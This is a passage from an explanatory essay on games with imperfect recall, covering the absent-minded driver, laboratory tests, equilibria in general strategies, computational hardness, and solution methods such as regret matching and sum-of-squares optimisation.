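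*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) applies the combination of causal theory and thirding to Newcomb's problem. An agent may take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. Causal theorists usually recommend taking both boxes, since the contents are already fixed. Cooper and colleagues consider an agent who may be a simulation run by the predictor. The simulated and the real choice then share an information set, much as the two exits do. If the agent gives each possibility probability 1/2, taking one box gains $1,000,000 in the simulation and loses $1,000 outside it. The average gain is $499,500, so causal theory now recommends taking one box. The paper extends the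 method to predictors who respond to the agent's probabilities in more complicated ways, but shows that it can fail when the response jumps.

A third view, logical decision theory, holds that the driver should choose as if determining what one decision procedure will produce wherever it runs. Yudkowsky explains in *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* that this makes the calculation at the exit identical to the one at the bar. The answer is 2/3, and the driver needs no belief about location to reach it. However, a driver who doubts that the present choice determines the choice at the other exit will not accept the premise.

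### A laboratory test

Two laboratory studies bear on whether people change their plans at the exit. Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, thought it impossible to make subjects absentminded by standard methods, so they tested Gilboa's two-agent version with pairs of people. Deck and Sarangi (2006), in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, made subjects absentminded by overloading them with similar road maps and a second task. But their subjects could not randomise afresh in the planning stage, so the experiment allowed no fair comparison with the plan made at the bar.

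Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2013), in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, removed that obstacle in an experiment with 144 students in Jena, Germany. The students first planned for 56 maps, which combined 14 sets of payoffs with four background colours. For each map they filled an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue", and the computer made a new draw from it at each exit. In the second stage they saw each map twice, among many others, and filled an urn each time. There was no time limit.

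In two versions of the second stage, a student's first choice for a map applied to the first exit and the second choice to the second. In the other two, the computer assigned the choices to the exits at random, so that remembering a map could not reveal the exit. One version of each kind also asked students to guess which exit they were at. One set of payoffs was 0, 40 and 10, the driver's own multiplied by ten. The average chances of continuing for those maps were:

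| Assignment of choices | Asked to guess? | Planned | At the exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order | Yes | 78% | 44% |
| In order | No | 77% | 53% |
| Random | Yes | 74% | 69% |
| Random | No | 80% | 76% |

The last gap is not statistically significant. But in ten of the payoff sets the second exit had the highest payoff, and for each of these, in all four versions, students on average continued less at the exits than they had planned.

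The direction of the change fits Piccione and Rubinstein's account of a driver tempted to exit. The 44% in the first row almost exactly matches their stable plan of 4/9, but the match is weak evidence because students in that version knew that second exits came later in the session, and they exited more as it went on. With random assignment, the gap shrinks to about four or five points, and the students still continue more often than the optimal 67%.

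The students' guesses about which exit they had reached suggest another explanation. With random assignment, a guess is no more likely to be right than a coin toss. Yet with the driver's payoffs, students continued with probability 75% when they guessed the first exit and 59% when they guessed the second. Levati and colleagues conclude that people sometimes act as if they knew which exit they had reached.

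## When there is an opponent

A player with no opponent never needs a general strategy. The payoff of a general strategy is an average of the payoffs of several behavioural strategies, so the best of those does at least as well by itself. An opponent can make a general strategy necessary, because the opponent may be able to exploit any single behavioural strategy.

### A second player who shares the prize

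General strategies are not always necessary when there is a second player. The slides by Jackson and colleagues reproduce a two-player game from Shoham and Leyton-Brown's textbook on multi-agent systems.

- Player 1 chooses L or R.
- After R, player 2 chooses U, which pays 5 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, or D, which pays 2 to each.
- After L, player 1 chooses L or R again and doesn't know that it is the second time. L now pays 1 to player 1 and nothing to player 2, while R pays 100 to each.

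Player 1 can reach the 100 only by choosing L and then R, which no pure strategy allows. "Always L" earns player 1 only 1, and "always R" earns 5 or 2. A player 1 limited to mixed strategies should therefore choose R. Player 2 replies with D, and each earns 2.

Now let player 1 choose L with probability p at each visit. Player 2's choice matters only when player 1 starts with R, and D is then better for player 2, so player 1 can count on D. Player 1's expected payoff is

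p² + 100p(1 − p) + 2(1 − p) = −99p² + 98p + 2,

which is largest at p = 98/198, just under one half, where it is about 26.25. Player 2 also gains, earning about 26.01 instead of 2. The pair "always R" and D is an equilibrium only as long as player 1 cannot randomise afresh at each visit.

A general strategy earns player 1 nothing extra here, because player 2 plays D anyway and so does not exploit a fixed p.

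### Two games in a row

The situation changes if player 2 wants to keep player 1's payoff down. Suppose player 1 plays the game adapted from Kuhn, in which a common draw helped, and then the two-visit game, in which only fresh draws helped. Player 2 pays player 1 the sum of the two payoffs. Player 1 knows which game is under way but remembers nothing that happened in the first once the second begins. (This combination is only an illustration, not Isbell's own example.)

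| Player 1 uses | First game | Second game | Guaranteed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural strategies | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Mixed strategies | 3/8 | 0 | 3/8 |
| General strategies | 3/8 | 1/4 | 5/8 |

The payoffs add up because player 2 moves only in the first game and neither game affects the other. Player 1 can guarantee 5/8 by choosing at random between two behavioural strategies before play. In the first game, player 1 plays In and S with probability 1/4, and Out and D with probability 3/4. Both strategies then toss a fair coin at each visit in the second game. Player 1 cannot guarantee more, since player 2 can hold the first payoff to 3/8 and the second can never exceed 1/4.

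Player 1 needs the advance draw only because of the opponent. If player 2 chose IN with a known, fixed probability, player 1 could work out which of the two behavioural strategies earned more and use it every time. Against an opponent who can adapt, using either one alone would be too predictable.

### Equilibria in general strategies

Isbell in 1957 and Alpern in 1988 proved that equilibria in general strategies exist for a class of games with imperfect recall. For finite games, the lists of numbers that Hillas and Kvasov use to prove Alpern's finiteness theorem also help to explain why. A list gives, for each outcome, the probability that the player's own moves allow it. In the two-visit game, a player who continues with probability p has the list

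(1 − p, p(1 − p), p²),

for exiting at the first visit, exiting at the second and never exiting. "Always exit" has the list (1, 0, 0) and "always continue" has (0, 0, 1). A player who tosses a fair coin between these plans before play has the average of the two lists, (1/2, 0, 1/2). No behavioural strategy has this list, because a zero in the middle means that p is 0 or 1.

The standard proof that an equilibrium exists requires each player's set of options to include the average of any two of its members. Behavioural strategies fail this, as the coin toss shows. Mixed strategies meet it, but they leave out lists such as (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), which a player gets by tossing a fair coin at each visit. General strategies include every behavioural strategy and every average of them, and each player's expected payoff is linear in that player's own list, so the standard proof applies.

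Alpern proved that an equilibrium strategy never needs to draw from more than a finite number of behavioural strategies. A draw from infinitely many would be hard to compute or even write down. Hillas and Kvasov add that the number needed is often below their general limit of one more than the number of outcomes, because outcomes that depend on the same moves by the player always have the same entry. For example, the textbook game has four outcomes, but two of them follow R at player 1's first move and both have the entry 1 − p. With only three different entries, player 1 needs at most four behavioural strategies instead of five.

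### The forgetful penalty shoot-out

If players cannot pick a plan at random before play, a game may have no equilibrium. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, illustrate this with a penalty kick. The shooter chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before kicking, having forgotten the first choice. The shot can succeed only if the two choices match. The goalkeeper, who cannot see either choice, then jumps left or right to block it.

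To keep the arithmetic simple, let a goal be worth 1 to the shooter and anything else 0. (The paper uses different payoffs, but the reasoning is the same.) If the shooter chooses left with probability p the first time and q the second, and the goalkeeper jumps left with probability g, the chance of a goal is

pq(1 − g) + (1 − p)(1 − q)g.

A shooter who chooses left both times scores with probability 1 − g, and one who chooses right both times scores with probability g. One of these is at least 1/2, so the shooter must score at least half the time in any equilibrium. But the goalkeeper can limit the scoring probability of any behavioural strategy to the smaller of pq and (1 − p)(1 − q). Their product is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller is at most 1/4. An equilibrium in behavioural strategies would therefore require the shooter to score at least half the time and at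 most a quarter of the time, which is impossible.

The shooter isn't absentminded, because the whistle separates the two decisions. The difficulty is coordinating them, as in the game adapted from Kuhn. If the shooter can toss one coin in advance to pick the side for both decisions, there is an equilibrium in which the goalkeeper also tosses a coin and half the penalties go in.

Tewolde and colleagues leave this solution aside because it would give the shooter a form of memory. Their objection has some merit, since a shooter who has forgotten a behavioural strategy can work it out again from the rules of the game, but cannot work out how a coin landed. Hillas and Kvasov instead see the problem in the definition of equilibrium. When we test whether a behavioural strategy is an equilibrium, we let the player switch to "left both times", which coordinates two choices, yet we don't allow random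 strategies that coordinate them. Hillas and Kvasov would allow coordination in the equilibrium strategy as well as in the switch.

### Forbidding coordination altogether

*On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) builds on the modified multiself approach to the absent-minded driver, in which a player can change only the present action. It proves that every finite game has an equilibrium of this kind, and that these equilibria reduce to standard ones when all players have perfect recall. In the shoot-out, one such equilibrium is for each player to toss a fair coin at every decision. The shooter then scores a quarter of the time and cannot do better by changing just one of the two choices.

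Their main example adds a policeman to the absent-minded driver. The driver is escaping along the highway, and the policeman waits either at the first exit or on the highway beyond both exits. A camera at the second exit means that the driver is always caught there. The driver gains 1 by escaping, at the policeman's expense, and a capture is worth 0 to both. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, and the policeman waits at the first exit with probability q, the driver escapes with probability

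p²q + (1 − p)(1 − q).

For any positive q, this expression curves upwards in p, so it is largest at p = 0 or p = 1. If q is 0, it equals 1 − p, which is largest at p = 0. The driver's best reply is therefore always a firm plan. But the policeman can catch a driver who follows a firm plan, so the game has no ordinary equilibrium in behavioural strategies.

Fresh draws don't help the absentminded driver here, because the only outcome they add, continuing once and then exiting, leads to the camera. A driver who tosses a coin before the trip between "always continue" and "always exit" escapes half the time wherever the policeman waits. If he instead makes a fresh draw each time and continues with probability p, his guaranteed chance of escape is the smaller of p² and 1 − p. This is largest when the two are equal, at p = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, where it is only about 0.382.

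The driver has the same probabilities in the equilibrium that Lambert and colleagues propose, where the policeman is at the first exit about 45% of the time. Against this policeman, a driver who could replace the whole plan would always exit and escape with probability 0.553. The rule forbids that change, and a driver who alters only the present action gains nothing.

Whether the rule is reasonable depends on who the player is. Lambert and colleagues think it fits Isbell's picture of an organisation whose agents cannot coordinate, and accept that mixed strategies may suit players with more control over their future actions. But even an organisation whose agents cannot talk to each other might send them all the same random instruction in advance, and then there seems to be little reason to forbid general strategies.

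### How hard the best strategy is to find

These examples are small enough to solve by hand. For larger games, it helps that a player's expected payoff is a polynomial in the action probabilities. Each play contributes its payoff multiplied by the probabilities of the moves along it. With absentmindedness, the same probability can appear several times in one term, which can raise the degree of the polynomial.

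Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, give the example of a driver with three exits who earns 10 at the third, 1 for passing them all, and nothing at the first two. Continuing with probability c earns

10c²(1 − c) + c³ = 10c² − 9c³,

a cubic. The best c is 20/27, which earns about 1.83, while the best firm plan earns 1.

The translation also works in reverse. For any polynomial in variables between 0 and 1, there is a one-player game with that polynomial as its expected payoff. For 2x²y − 3xyz, a fair coin toss chooses between two branches, and x, y and z are the probabilities of answering "yes" at three information sets. On the first branch, the player visits the x set twice and the y set once, and earns 4 for answering yes every time. On the second branch, the player visits each set once and loses 6 for three yeses. All other plays earn 0. The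 coin toss gives each branch probability 1/2, so the expected payoff is 2x²y − 3xyz.

Finding the best strategy is therefore as hard as maximising polynomials in general. Koller and Megiddo showed in 1992 that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast method. The problem remains NP-hard without absentmindedness. With perfect recall, fast methods exist both for one player and for two players in a zero-sum game.

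The 2024 paper by Tewolde and colleagues shows that deciding whether a game with several players has an equilibrium in behavioural strategies is harder still, even if the answer may be slightly inexact. Checking a proposed equilibrium requires ruling out a better strategy for each player, which is already the hard one-player problem. The result holds even for two-player zero-sum games in which only one player forgets.

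An equilibrium in which players consider changing only their present action is easier to find. One always exists, and the paper shows that computing it to high precision is about as hard as computing an ordinary equilibrium in games without forgetting. For a single player, a rough approximation takes little time to compute. An exact answer may be irrational, as with the fleeing driver's (√5 − 1)/2.

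### Methods that help

In *Simplifying Imperfect Recall Games*, Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) try to make games easier to solve by rearranging them to have A-loss recall, a simple kind of forgetting in which players remember where they made each choice and forget only what they chose. One-player games of this kind can be solved quickly.

Suppose a player sees a card, makes a bet that depends on it, then forgets both and calls heads or tails. This isn't A-loss recall, because the player has forgotten the card as well as their own action. But the probability of a play is a product, so the order of its factors doesn't matter. We can let the player call heads or tails first, forget the call, and then see the card and bet. The payoffs stay the same for every behavioural strategy, and the player now forgets only their own call.

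Reordering isn't always enough, but Gimbert and colleagues prove that every game without absentmindedness has an equivalent game with A-loss recall. The new game can be exponentially larger, so it may still be hard to solve. The method doesn't work for the two-visit game, whose payoff p(1 − p) contains a p². In a game with A-loss recall, play never reaches the same information set twice, so the payoff cannot contain the square of a probability.

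A method that does cover absentmindedness uses the fact that squares are never negative. For the driver who wants to get home,

4/3 − (4p − 3p²) = 3(p − 2/3)².

The right-hand side cannot be negative, so no p yields more than 4/3, and p = 2/3 yields exactly that. In *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026) apply this idea to imperfect recall in general. A computer searches for the smallest upper limit it can prove with squares, some multiplied by expressions such as p and 1 − p, which are never negative for a valid strategy. If the limit is still too high, the computer repeats the search, allowing squares of higher degree.

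For one player, these limits approach the best possible payoff, and in almost all games they reach it after finitely many rounds. Without absentmindedness, they always reach it, after a number of rounds that depends on the number of information sets. For several players, Zheng and colleagues adapt the method to find an equilibrium in behavioural strategies or prove that there is none, again in finitely many rounds for almost all games. But each round requires a larger computation than the last, so the hardness results still apply.

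In a 2026 paper, Tewolde and colleagues tested faster methods that are not guaranteed to find the best strategy. They ran them on 61 one-player problems, searching for strategies that the player cannot improve by changing one action at a time. A commercial program that searches for the true optimum finished only on tiny problems.

The most successful methods were versions of regret matching. For each action, the computer keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the current strategy. It then chooses actions in proportion to the positive totals. These methods were usually many times faster than gradient descent, the standard approach, which changes the strategy step by step in the direction that raises the payoff. They also found strategies at least as good. Such a strategy can still be far from the best, for the same reason that a poor plan can pass the driver's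 one-exit test.

Much of the interest in these methods comes from computer poker. A program that forgets unimportant details of earlier rounds has room to represent the current one more precisely, and the first programs to beat top professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em did this. The methods also apply to teams whose members cannot communicate during play, such as bridge partners, because one can treat such a team as a single forgetful player. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, convert such games into ones with perfect recall, though the converted game may again be exponentially larger. In their setting, a mixed strategy is a joint plan that the team draws before play, and a behavioural strategy has each member randomise alone. They assume that players always know how many moves have gone before, which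 rules out absentmindedness.

A software agent may not know whether it has acted before if several copies of it run in the same environment, or if developers test it in simulation before using it in the real world. Absentmindedness can therefore arise in either case, and copies with the same instructions and information are then in the same position as Isbell's agents.
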